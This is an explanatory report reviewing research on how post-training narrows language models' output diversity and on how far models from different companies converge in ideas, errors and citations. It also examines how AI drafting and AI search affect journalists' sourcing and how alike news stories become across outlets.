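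In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much variety Olmo 3 lost at different stages of training. Olmo 3 is a small model whose developers publish every intermediate version. The tests covered 15 tasks, with 16 answers to each request. The Think variant, which learned from sample answers written by two other AI models, lost 62% of the base model's variety at that stage and another 4 percentage points in preference training. The Instruct variant, which learned from a wider set of sources, lost 38% at the sample-answer stage and another 23 points in preference training. Both ended up with little more than a third of the original variety.

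In two of the tasks, the models summarized news articles, from CNN and the *Daily Mail* in one and from the BBC in the other. For the Instruct variant, the average similarity between summaries of the same CNN or *Daily Mail* article rose from 0.72 in the base model to 0.78 after training on sample answers and 0.93 after preference training. For BBC articles, it rose from 0.55 to 0.72 and then 0.92. Preference training accounted for most of the increase in both tasks.

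The summaries also got much better. An AI judge preferred the base model's summaries to the reference versions 26–48% of the time, and the finished models' summaries 83–95% of the time, so some of the lost variety must have been bad summaries. Karouzos and colleagues could separate the loss of bad answers from the loss of variety among good ones only on tasks with checkable answers. When they looked only at correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions, but less than 10% remained on one programming test. Nobody knows where news summaries fall in that range.

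Across the 15 tasks, variety of wording mostly held steady or rose while variety of meaning fell, so a post-trained model can produce the same content in different words. The similarity scores measure little about form. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), people rated 90 pairs of chatbot answers. Embedding similarity correlated moderately with how alike they found the meaning (0.42) but not significantly with how alike they found the form (0.14). Two summaries that score 0.93 probably have similar content, but one could be a list and the other three paragraphs.

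### Which topics gain and lose

A similarity score also doesn't show what has gone missing. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) looked for missing topics in models' answers about climate change. For each of eight families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, they compared the base version with a post-trained version of similar size and a larger post-trained one. They wrote 64 variations of a request to describe, in a sentence, the best or most promising solution, and ran each 50 times on every model. Software then extracted the key terms and sorted them into 48 topics, with 89% accuracy in a manual check.

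Post-training most clearly increased mentions of renewable energy, and energy efficiency also came to appear in nearly every response. Social and political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy appeared less often. For example, one base model described a transformation of society that began with economic justice, while its post-trained version recommended renewables with carbon capture.

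Peter and colleagues found that the odds of renewable energy appearing were about 45 times higher in the large post-trained models than in the base models. They report this as almost 50 times more likely, but the increase in probability can be much smaller than the increase in odds. If a base model mentioned renewables in 10% of its answers, its odds would be 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 45 gives 5 to 1, or a probability of 83%, which is a large increase but only about eightfold. The large models also differed from the base models in both size and training, so this comparison can't separate the two effects.

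In a second test, on poverty and homelessness, the average distance between key terms fell from 0.71 to 0.59 after post-training across the same eight model families. Universal basic income and job retraining became more prominent, while reform of pensions and landlords' practices became less so. In the climate test, post-training seemed to favour technical remedies over political ones. That pattern doesn't hold here, because basic income is a radical political remedy. The political effects of post-training need separate evidence.

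Peter and colleagues also tested four cheap, fast models from major developers, such as Claude Haiku and GPT-5 Nano. These mostly showed the same pattern as the open models, sometimes more strongly, but they mentioned nuclear power and carbon pricing much more often. A provider's next release may therefore change which solution a newspaper's drafts leave out.

Asking for one sentence on the "best" solution makes the narrowing look worse than it might in an article. A model that names renewables every time may still list alternatives if asked for ten. But reporters do ask for short answers, and someone in a hurry will use the model's first answer.

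### The range of facts

Longer answers leave more room for variation. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 differently worded requests such as "write me an essay about" the topic. They broke 1.7 million responses into 70 million factual claims and grouped claims that meant the same thing.

Their measure of range is the effective number of claims, which is the number of equally common claims that would give the same diversity. It equals exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each claim's share of the total. For the three leads above, it is 2.8 before preference training and 1.9 after, with β at 0.25. The trained model could still write all three leads, but its output is about as diverse as if it chose equally between two.

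Every model produced a narrower range of claims than the top 40 Google results for the same topics. GPT-5 had the widest range of the models, averaging 2,621 effective claims against 3,110 for the web pages. Wright and colleagues think the true gap is larger, because they had too few web pages to capture everything a search would turn up. A reporter who reads widely on a subject will find more facts than one who questions a chatbot in many different ways.

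The range has generally grown with newer releases, though. GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3 had the largest increases, and only the Qwen family didn't follow the trend. Larger models had a narrower range than smaller ones, possibly because they memorize more and repeat it. The measure doesn't account for whether claims are true, so part of any model's range may be false claims.

Qiu and colleagues found an apparently opposite trend, with newer models repeating themselves more. They gave 279 requests to five families of models released between 2024 and 2026 and sampled 30 answers to each. The similarity among a model's answers changed significantly on 22 measures of wording, structure and meaning, and it rose in newer models on 17 of them.

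The two results are compatible because Wright and colleagues varied the request 200 times, while Qiu and colleagues repeated the same one. A newer model may contain more knowledge and still give a more predictable answer to any particular question. Two reporters who paste in the same press release and ask for 400 words are repeating a request, as in Qiu and colleagues' study.

### Getting more variety from one model

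Since post-training leaves much of a model's knowledge in place, changing the prompt can restore some of the variety. Zhang and colleagues propose asking for several answers with their probabilities, a method they call verbalized sampling. A reporter could type "Give me five possible leads for this story, with the probability of each." If one lead is much more likely than the others, the model will produce it when asked for a single lead, but the most likely response to a request for several is a varied list.

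In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as a plain request. With the fully preference-trained Tulu 3, it kept the poems' variety score at about 30%, compared with 11% for a plain request. Human raters also found the results more varied. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they scored pairs of jokes at 1.83 with plain requests, 2.93 when the model wrote a list and 3.01 when it added probabilities.

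Verbalized sampling asks a model for a list of responses with their probabilities. For jokes, most of the gain in variety came from asking for a list. The probabilities made more difference for poems. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that on simple questions with many correct answers, verbalized sampling did about as well as telling the model to give all the answers, and sometimes worse. A newsroom could probably get much of the benefit by asking for several alternatives, without the probabilities.

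Peter and colleagues tried something similar with the four fast models. They told each one to brainstorm, step by step, solutions that were as different as possible before answering the original question. The answers became more varied, and renewable energy became less dominant. But alternative economic systems still hardly appeared, and clean transport became rarer.

ClimateGPT, a model specialized for climate questions, kept more variety than any other post-trained model in the study, and its mix of topics was closest to that of the base models. But it too neglected alternative economic systems. The study tested only one specialized model, so ClimateGPT's better results may owe more to its particular training data than to specialization.

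Asking a model for a list of leads helps a newspaper stand out only if someone chooses from the list. Rival reporters who ask the same model for five leads may get nearly the same five, and if each uses the first, their stories will be no more varied than if they had asked for only one.

### When the reporter supplies the material

In most of these experiments, the model received only an open question. A reporter supplies notes, quotes and instructions, which settle many decisions the model would otherwise make. If an editor wants the night drive in the first sentence, it goes there, even if the model would have been unlikely to put it there.

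The notes for a news story rarely settle everything about it. They may fix every fact and quotation but leave open which comes first, which gets one line and which the story omits. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, distinguish requests that have many valid answers because they are vague from precise requests that still have many. A request for a news story resembles the second kind. As an example of that kind, they asked leading models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs, but the models gave Euclid's every time.

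Olmo 3's news summaries are the closest evidence, because the model was given the whole article. Its finished versions still produced much more uniform summaries than the base model did. Supplying source text therefore does not prevent similar drafts when every outlet supplies the same text, such as a press release or an agency dispatch.

Different material should make the drafts less alike. When Wright and colleagues gave the models varied selections of passages from web pages, the effective number of claims rose by about 70%. If the daily pastes in an interview with a health economist and the town paper pastes in one with a pregnant woman, the model has different facts and voices to work with. AI drafting is therefore most likely to make outlets alike on stories where they already used the same source, and less likely when each did its own reporting. This is an inference, since none of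 these studies compared drafts from rival newsrooms.

The model's usual patterns may also reappear when it has to write something the reporter's notes don't cover. Reporters often want a paragraph of background or a sentence on what could happen next. A request like "Add two lines on how the town could keep its ward" is open-ended, much like the questions Peter and colleagues asked about climate. They warn that a model's preferences can persist even when the documents it receives support a different answer.

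House style is a weaker safeguard against similar drafts than notes are. A style guide can give one paper shorter sentences or a drier tone, but many guides ask for similar things. Instructions about style also have a limited effect on content. When Wu and colleagues told Llama-2-chat to write each review as a particular named person, the share of books with almost unanimous praise fell from 82% to 58%, which was still about twenty times the share in human reviews.

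Training a model on a newspaper's own articles may work better. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that further training on a set of target texts can bring the variety of a model's output closer to that of the texts, whether the output was too uniform or too varied before. The newspaper's drafts would then reflect its archive, so a newspaper that has mostly printed agency copy would get drafts in the agency's style.

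## Whether models from different companies write alike

If one company's model tends to open hospital stories with the deficit, a newspaper could avoid this by switching to another company's model, but only if that model doesn't do the same. Researchers have compared models from many companies, mostly on creative writing and open-ended questions, and found considerable overlap in the ideas they produce. They disagree about how much of this overlap is surprising, since any two sensible answers to the same question will have something in common.

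### The Artificial Hivemind study

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had typed into a chatbot. They had each model answer 100 of these requests 50 times each. Their main analysis covers 25 models, including ones from OpenAI and DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models.

The researchers turned the answers into embeddings and calculated the average cosine similarity for each pair of models. The averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3's answers had an average similarity of 0.81 to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.82 to those of a Qwen model. Answers from a single model were often even more alike. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8.

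Some models also used the same phrases. When asked to describe a collection of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Some of those words were in the request, but "elevate" and "eye-catching" were not. Two models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, but both were Qwen models, so this match is not evidence that different companies' models write alike.

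### What to compare the scores with

Jiang and colleagues contrasted the similarity of 0.8 with the 0.1 to 0.2 they found for randomly paired answers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that this baseline is too low. Randomly paired answers mostly respond to different requests, so one might introduce an invented religion while the other explains what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Two answers to the same request share a topic, some vocabulary and often a length, whoever writes them.

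Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter baseline, the similarity between answers that respond to the same request with different ideas. For example, one answer might compare time to a river and another might compare it to a thief. The researchers grouped answers from 43 of the original study's models by idea, using a clustering algorithm on the answers' embeddings for 50 requests and a language model to label the answers to 15.

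| Pairs of answers | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Different requests | median about 0.11 |
| Same request, different ideas | median 0.70 to 0.72 |
| Same request, two different models | average 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Same request, one model | average above 0.8 in 79% of cases |

Depending on the method, 20% or 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61.2% of same-request pairs in the original study. The models therefore repeated themselves more than a shared topic can explain.

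But the 61.2% comes from pairs of answers by the same model, so it is mainly evidence that each model repeats itself. The evidence that models from different companies write alike is weaker. The least similar pairs of models had an average similarity of 0.71, about the same as answers with different ideas, and the most similar pairs were only about 0.1 higher.

The stricter baseline could also hide some convergence. It consists entirely of model-written answers, so if all the models share a style, that style raises the baseline too. Answers from people would help settle this, but Jiang and colleagues collected none. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some for three requests, but left the submissions out because they suspected that chatbots had written most of them.

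Another of the original measurements also lacks a human baseline. Jiang and colleagues pooled all 1,250 answers to each request and picked out the 50 most alike, which came from about eight models on average. All 50 would come from one model if every model had a completely distinct way of answering, and they would come from about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody knows how many people the 50 most similar answers would come from if 25 people had each written 50.

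### The river of time

Jiang and colleagues' main illustration was a request for a metaphor about time. They reported that the 25 models' answers formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and used a language model to identify what each answer compared time to.

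They found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. Of the answers they obtained from the original team, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving.

Most answers compared time to a river, so the models still look unoriginal even if the answers share one dominant metaphor instead of forming two clusters. But people have made this comparison since antiquity, and might make it just as often if asked. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so the results for time exaggerate how alike the models are in general.

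### Comparisons with people

Studies that include human answers give stronger evidence of convergence. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three creativity tests to 102 people and seven models from seven companies. Each person and model had to list unusual uses for everyday objects, produce a chain of associated words, and name ten words as unrelated as possible. On all three tests, the models' answers resembled each other much more than the people's did.

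| Test | Average similarity between models | Average similarity between people |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Word chains | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Unrelated words | 0.34 | 0.18 |

The models were about as original as the people when Wenger and Kenett scored each answer separately. A reader would have to compare several models' lists to notice how similar they were. Similarity between news stories could go unnoticed too, since most people don't read three papers' accounts of one event.

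Wenger and Kenett also compared five versions of Meta's Llama with the seven unrelated models on the unusual-uses test. The average similarity was 0.56 in both groups. Using models from different companies did not produce much more variety than using different versions of Llama, though with so few models the test could easily have missed a small difference.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) compares complete short stories, which are closer to journalism than lists of words are because they have an order of events and an outcome. Thennal and Hatzel had ten models write stories from 44 prompts taken from a Reddit writing forum, and collected stories of 200 to 300 words that people had posted in response to the same prompts. Annotators then read three stories at a time and decided which of two was closer in plot and theme to the third.

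When the third story came from a model, the annotators matched it with a story from another company or model, rather than a person's, 91% of the time. When a person had written it, they still matched it with a model's story rather than another person's 73% of the time, although only 11 of the 100 sets tested this. An automated comparison of all the stories gave a similar result, matching a person's story with another person's only 31% of the time. Thennal and Hatzel suggest that leading models write a kind of average story, which is fairly close to many human stories even though those stories are far from each other.

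The choice of model still mattered. Given a second story from the same model and one from a different model, the annotators chose the same model's story 89% of the time. Two newspapers with different providers would probably get stories that are less similar than if they shared a model, but more similar than stories by two human writers.

Drafting news also involves deciding which facts matter. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that models agree with each other more than human readers do about what is important in a text. Some human disagreement is inconsistency, though. The paper cites earlier research in which people chose different sentences when they repeated the task later. When two editors lead with different facts, the reason may be different priorities or this kind of inconsistency.

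### Similar ideas in different styles

Models can share ideas and still have recognizable styles. Desai and colleagues used a detection test to tell Anthropic, Google and OpenAI texts apart, so the three companies' models do not write identically.

Qiu and colleagues measured which features differ most between models. On their scale, a score near 1 means two models' answers are as alike as repeated answers from one model, and a score near 0 means they are no more alike than random pairs. The standard phrases that models use to begin and end their answers scored lowest, at about 0.1, while vocabulary range scored 0.33 and length 0.43. News editors would probably delete many of these standard phrases, so published stories may be more alike than the raw drafts.

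Qiu and colleagues found that, on three representative measures, models released between 2024 and 2026 became more consistent with themselves but less like one another. If this continues, a newspaper's choice of provider could affect its style more than older studies suggest.

A model's selection of content is harder to change than its style. In a small experiment, *Are all LLMs the same?*, the journalist Kayser-Bril (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for lists of 200 dates in world history. On average, two ChatGPT lists had 18 events in common out of 100, and a ChatGPT list and a Gemini list had 14. Although the lists mostly differed, the fall of Rome appeared hundreds of times across more than 70,000 entries, and the fall of Angkor never did. A score based on shared events does not measure such common omissions.

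### Shared mistakes

Newspapers that use models from different companies might also repeat the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied this with multiple-choice questions, where it is easy to see whether two models give the same wrong answer.

| Set of questions | Models | Same answer when both were wrong | Expected from random guessing |
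|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Two models from the same company were more likely to share errors, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2 on Helm. But accurate models also tended to share errors, even when their makers and designs differed. If newspapers each choose one of the best models, using different companies may therefore protect them less from shared errors than they would expect.

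Random guessing is a weak baseline here too. Some questions have one tempting wrong option, which would also attract people. An error in the answer key would also make two correct models appear to share a mistake. Kim and colleagues did not compare the models' shared errors with those of human test-takers.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. These correlations exaggerate how similarly the models reason, because forecasting errors depend partly on how events turn out. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, since on each question both would be wrong by the same amount in the same direction.

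In news, shared errors matter most when a model adds information the reporter did not supply. Suppose two newspapers ask different models for a line of background on maternity closures, and both models give the same wrong national figure. A reader who sees the figure in both newspapers may take the second as confirmation of the first.

### Why the models converge

One likely cause is that companies train their models on much of the same text. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to large shared collections such as those made from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Kayser-Bril reports that Emily Wenger's laboratory found that models produced more similar outputs when their training data overlapped more.

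Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, looked for convergence in base models, which have had no post-training. They gave three base models the beginning of a helpful assistant's reply and had them complete a metaphor. The table shows each model's most frequent choice and how often it appeared in 100 attempts.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river (87%) | thief (85%) | thief (76%) |
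| Doubt | shadow (51%) | shadow (30%) | shadow (37%) |
| Language | bridge (21%) | bridge (56%) | bridge (43%) |
| Hope | light (33%) | candle (29%) | lighthouse (34%) |
| Nostalgia | time machine (30%) | blanket (31%) | ghost (16%) |

All three models tended to use the same metaphor for doubt and for language, and related ones for hope. Without the assistant-style opening, their answers were more varied. Base models may therefore already tend towards certain answers, which post-training makes them give more consistently. This fits the finding that post-training narrows a model's output, but suggests that the shared answers come from earlier training.

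Fortier and colleagues also tried to train Llama to favour new metaphors. They added one example of an odd metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, to about a thousand sample answers, but the model kept using its usual ones. It adopted the new metaphor for time only when they repeated the example five to seven times. The experiment covers five topics, and the researchers did not examine the original training text, so they can't say where the model's usual metaphors came from.

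Shared preference data could explain other similarities. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, generated 20,000 stories with four current models and found that 88.3% of them contained words from a list of 11. The list included lighthouses, jobs such as clockmaker, and the names Elias, Mara and Elara. These words are uncommon in published fiction and in the text used for early training, but they occur in preference data that all four companies' models probably learned from.

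Both explanations could be true. "Time is a river" was common long before chatbots, so models could easily have learned it from ordinary text. Elara the lighthouse keeper was not a common character before then and probably came from post-training. In news, learning from ordinary text could spread established journalistic clichés, while post-training could give many papers a phrase that few journalists had used before.

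Models may also write alike because developers often train them on synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote, and the new model can pick up the older one's habits. This can also happen by accident, since the web now contains a lot of AI text. Jiang and colleagues suggest synthetic data as a possible cause of the overlap they found, but did not test it. In the test by Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 mistook Kimi K3's texts for Claude's. That is consistent with Kimi having learned from Claude's outputs, but doesn't prove that it did.

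No study has measured how much each cause contributes. Knowing this would matter to newspapers because a provider can change its preference data fairly quickly but would find it much harder to replace the public web as training data.

### Prompting for variety

Jiang and colleagues concluded that companies need to fix the problem in training, because a sampling method meant to increase variety had helped only a little. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this conclusion rests on a test of just one method. They tried five rewordings of the metaphor request with 15 models and 12 topics. One asked for an original metaphor without clichés, another told the model to think like a poet, and a third told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something else.

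All five made the answers more varied on most measures. The poet version worked best and more than tripled one measure of how widely the pooled answers spread. Among answers whose idea the labelling model could identify, the share that used the most common idea for a topic fell from 48% to about 34% with the strongest rewordings.

The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, however, and the labelling model could not identify a main idea in about 40% of the reworded answers, up from 20%. The researchers did not assess quality, so some of these answers may have been original and others merely obscure. The rewordings also increased the variety among each model's own answers more clearly than the differences between models. A newspaper that uses such a prompt may get less predictable drafts that are still not distinctive to its AI provider.

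Prompts seem to help less with whole stories. Thennal and Hatzel had models write stories in turn, showing each one all the other models' earlier stories and asking for something as different as possible. The new stories still resembled other models' stories much more than human-written ones. A newspaper would have difficulty using even this method, because its reporters can't see a rival's draft before publication.

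Wenger and Kenett also tried demanding bold answers and promising the model $200 for the highest creativity score. The average similarity between models on the unusual-uses test fell from 0.54 to 0.42, still well above the 0.26 for people. Telling the models to be bland and unoriginal also reduced similarity slightly, to 0.51, so part of the larger drop may have come from simply changing the instructions. *IDEAFix* (2026), a study of prompts for creative ideas, found that some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but different companies' models still proposed similar ideas, mostly digital technology.

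### Drafts from the same notes

No published experiment appears to have given several companies' models the same reporter's notes and compared the resulting stories. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) comes close. It uses GPT, Llama and other models to rewrite existing news articles, but it examines how the rewrites change the similarity of coverage across a market, not how much rival companies' drafts differ.

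*Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) compared news text from six open models by three developers. Every pair of models scored above 0.996 for similarity in how often they used various grammatical constructions. These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline, because all English news relies heavily on the same common constructions. They also don't measure whether the models would choose the same lead or quote.

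The studies of metaphors and stories probably overstate how alike news drafts would be if each reporter gave the model different interviews. They may understate the similarity if every reporter pasted in the same press release, because the models would then start from the same facts and quotations.

Researchers could directly test whether models from different companies write alike by giving the same notes on the maternity ward to several companies' models and to several reporters working without AI. They could compare which facts came first, whom each story quoted and what it left out. They would also need several drafts from each model, to see whether changing provider made more difference than asking the same model again. If the reporters' stories were as alike as the models', the notes would be the most likely cause of the similarity.

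## How journalists' sourcing and writing change when they use a model

Two reporters can get the same draft from a model and publish quite different stories. One might call a union for comment and rewrite the opening, while the other corrects a name and files the draft. The model can also affect a story before drafting, if a reporter uses it to look for background or people to quote.

The study closest to this question comes from South Korea. For *Large Language Models in the Institutional Press*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 43 journalists, which led them to focus on how quickly a story appears, how many sources it uses and how original those sources are. They then collected 1,073,742 articles from 111 news outlets and worked with industry experts to detect those that journalists had written with a model's help without disclosing it.

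The researchers compared articles about the same event and found that those written with a model's help appeared sooner but cited fewer sources. The drop was especially large for visible primary sources, which are first-hand sources readers can see in the text, such as a witness or an original document. Comparing articles about different events could mislead if journalists mostly used models for routine news, because a story about a road closure needs fewer sources than one about a corruption case. The paper's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

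Using fewer sources can make outlets' stories more or less alike, depending on which sources they drop. Suppose a daily, a broadcaster and a town paper each quote a hospital's chief executive and one other person. The daily quotes an economist, the broadcaster a union official and the town paper a pregnant woman. Any two stories then share one of the three people they quote between them, an overlap of 33%. The overlap falls to zero if all three outlets drop the chief executive, and rises to 100% if they quote only the chief executive.

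An earlier version of the Korean project suggests that journalists who use a model tend to cite fewer sources that other outlets don't have. In *News Quality vs. Promptness*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues studied two major news organizations that had introduced AI writing assistants. They compared 941 assisted articles with 7,230 human-written ones about identical events. The assisted articles came out faster, but their sources were less diverse and less unique, and readers engaged with them less. GPT-4o identified the sources in each article and probably missed some, but this would distort the comparison only if it missed them more often in one group than in the other.

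### Why the sources disappear

Even when the articles being compared cover the same event, workload could explain a link between model use and sourcing. A reporter with three stories due by six o'clock may turn to a model and also make fewer phone calls.

Zhang, Lee and colleagues addressed this partly by following individual journalists over time, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if journalists who adopt a model go from an average of 4 visible sources per story to 3, while those who don't go from 4 to 3.8, the estimated effect is a loss of 0.8 sources, because 0.2 of the adopters' drop would probably have happened anyway. In the real data, adoption was associated with a lasting reduction in visible sources. The method rules out fixed differences between journalists as the cause, but some may have adopted a model just as their workload grew. The team therefore also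 ran a randomized experiment, in which chance decided who got a model's help.

The experiment and comparisons between different kinds of articles pointed to two mechanisms. The model retrieves a narrow set of sources and includes only some of them in its text, and the journalist searches less actively and evaluates information less carefully. The researchers call the second mechanism "metacognitive regulation", a term from psychology for how people monitor and steer their own thinking. Journalists probably do less of this checking because a fluent draft looks finished. A reporter can see that a page of rough notes includes nobody from the union, but is less likely to notice the gap in 400 words of smooth prose.

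Better search software would help with the first mechanism but could make the second worse, because a reporter has less reason to check a tool that is usually right.

Some of the missing sources may have been consulted but not named. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI about 140 recent Canadian news articles, with web search switched on. The answers linked to a Canadian news site 52% of the time but named a Canadian source in the text only 28% of the time. When the researchers asked for sources directly, between 74% and 97% of answers named one, depending on the model. These were answers to readers' questions, and a model drafting from interview notes might behave differently. But if drafting tools also leave out names by default, telling them to keep every attribution could restore some of the sources that disappeared in Korea,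 though only those the journalists had consulted.

### Looking for news with a chatbot

Reporters often begin by reading what others have published, and a model with web access can find those articles for them. In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) tested how wide a range of outlets such a search returns. Every evening for a week in May 2025, they asked three models for the ten latest English-language articles on each of 24 topics, including the Gaza war and American tariffs, and ran the same searches on Google News.

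| System | Links returned | Different outlets in total | Average number of outlets per topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 1,677 | 291 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 860 | 117 | 15.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,252 | 157 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1,657 | 127 | 11.1 |

The gap between Gemini and Google News was not statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini differed most clearly from Google News. It returned almost as many links, but took them from fewer than half as many outlets and distributed them more unequally among those outlets.

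Homogenization depends even more on whether two reporters who ask the same question get the same links. Minici and colleagues ran each of ten searches ten times with GPT-4o-mini and measured the overlap between two lists as the number of shared links divided by the number of distinct links across both lists. The median was 0.8, which means that two lists of ten would have about nine links in common.

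Reporters who use different models may find different material. Claude often returned official bodies and advocacy groups, such as the White House and Human Rights Watch, while GPT-4o-mini returned the largest share of conventional news sites. GPT-4o-mini also ranked 68 outlets that partner with OpenAI higher than the other systems did, and gave them a larger share of its links. The partnerships may be the reason, although an outlet that lets OpenAI's software read its pages may just be easier for the model to find.

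The three companies have since replaced these models, two of which (GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) were small and cheap even at the time of the audit. The instructions described the user as a news reader, not a journalist. The audit also left out local news, where a town reporter who asks about the local maternity ward may find only two or three relevant articles with any tool.

*Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) seems to contradict the audit. It reports that AI search tools draw on pages well beyond those that ordinary Google results put first. Fewer than half of the links in Google's AI summaries overlapped with the top ten ordinary results, and most of the tools cited less popular sites. A reporter who normally reads only the first page of results could therefore find new sources. But if the same tool sends every reporter to the same obscure page, their stories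 will still share that source.

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) measures how concentrated the citations are in 2,848 answers by four AI search tools to questions about politics, health and the environment. It uses the Gini index, which is 0 if a tool cites every site equally often and approaches 1 if nearly all its citations go to one site. ChatGPT scored 0.65, Gemini 0.60, Perplexity 0.56 and Copilot 0.49. These scores suggest that concentration depends on the tool, but without a score for ordinary search, they don't show that AI made citations more concentrated.

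Even without a model, reporters often choose from a small pool of familiar sources, mostly officials and other powerful people, according to earlier research summarized in *A Large-scale Study of Social Media Sources in News Articles* (2018). A model could widen coverage by suggesting a midwife or a patients' group to a reporter who always calls the hospital's press office. In the Korean data, though, the average effect was to narrow coverage.

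### How much of a draft reaches readers

Heavy editing could remove much of what a model contributes. *Breaking News* (2024) uses WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to examine how much journalists edit a model's drafts. The researchers found conversations that appeared to come from journalists at two news agencies and matched the model's drafts to articles published online. Some of these journalists had pasted in articles from other agencies, or confidential correspondence with sources, and asked the model to write a news story.

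The median ROUGE-L similarity between draft and published article was 0.62. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between, and compares its length with the length of the texts. If a draft and an article each had 400 words, a score of 0.62 would mean that 248 of the draft's words appeared in the article in the same order.

The true figure for journalists in general may be lower, because a heavily rewritten draft would be harder to match to an article. Two agencies are also a very small sample. But the cases show how a model can pass one outlet's facts, quotations and probably its frame to another outlet.

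### Experiments with co-writing

Published articles rarely show which words came from the journalist and which from the model, but experiments can record this because the researchers control the writing software. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He hired 38 people with experience in writing or copy-editing to write opinion essays of about 300 words on questions such as what students most need to learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. When working with a model, the writer could press a key to see five possible continuations, then accept, edit or ignore them.

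The writers produced 300 essays in 100 sessions, ten for each combination of topic and method. The researchers summarized each essay as a list of main points, then compared it with the other nine written on the same topic with the same method and averaged the similarities.

| Measure | Writing alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of main points (ROUGE-L) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
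| Distinct five-word phrases, as a share of all | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Distinct main points, as a share of all | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |

Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than the others. The increase in average similarity is only 8%, but the share of main points that repeated an earlier one roughly doubled, from 5.9% to 12.3%. (The last row depends on how similar two points must be to count as the same, but InstructGPT had the lowest share at every cut-off.)

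GPT-3 had no significant effect on the essays' similarity, even though writers accepted its suggestions as often as InstructGPT's and it wrote slightly more of the text (36% vs. 32%). But InstructGPT's five continuations resembled each other nearly twice as much as GPT-3's did, which fits the evidence that post-training narrows a model's output. The writers' own sentences were no more repetitive with a model's help, so the convergence came from the text that InstructGPT added.

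Padmakumar and He's findings suggest that the parts reporters write themselves stay distinctive, which is fairly reassuring for journalism. But they studied only single interactions between writers and models, and they caution that the pattern might change with repeated use. Other experiments have found that a model's suggestions can shift writers' opinions.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) studied writers who could get ideas from a model but wrote the text themselves. They asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and the last could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

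Access to five ideas raised the stories' ratings for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness by 9.0%. The usefulness rating included how suitable a story was for its audience and for publication. Writers who had scored lowest on a word test of creativity beforehand gained the most, and those who had scored highest gained very little.

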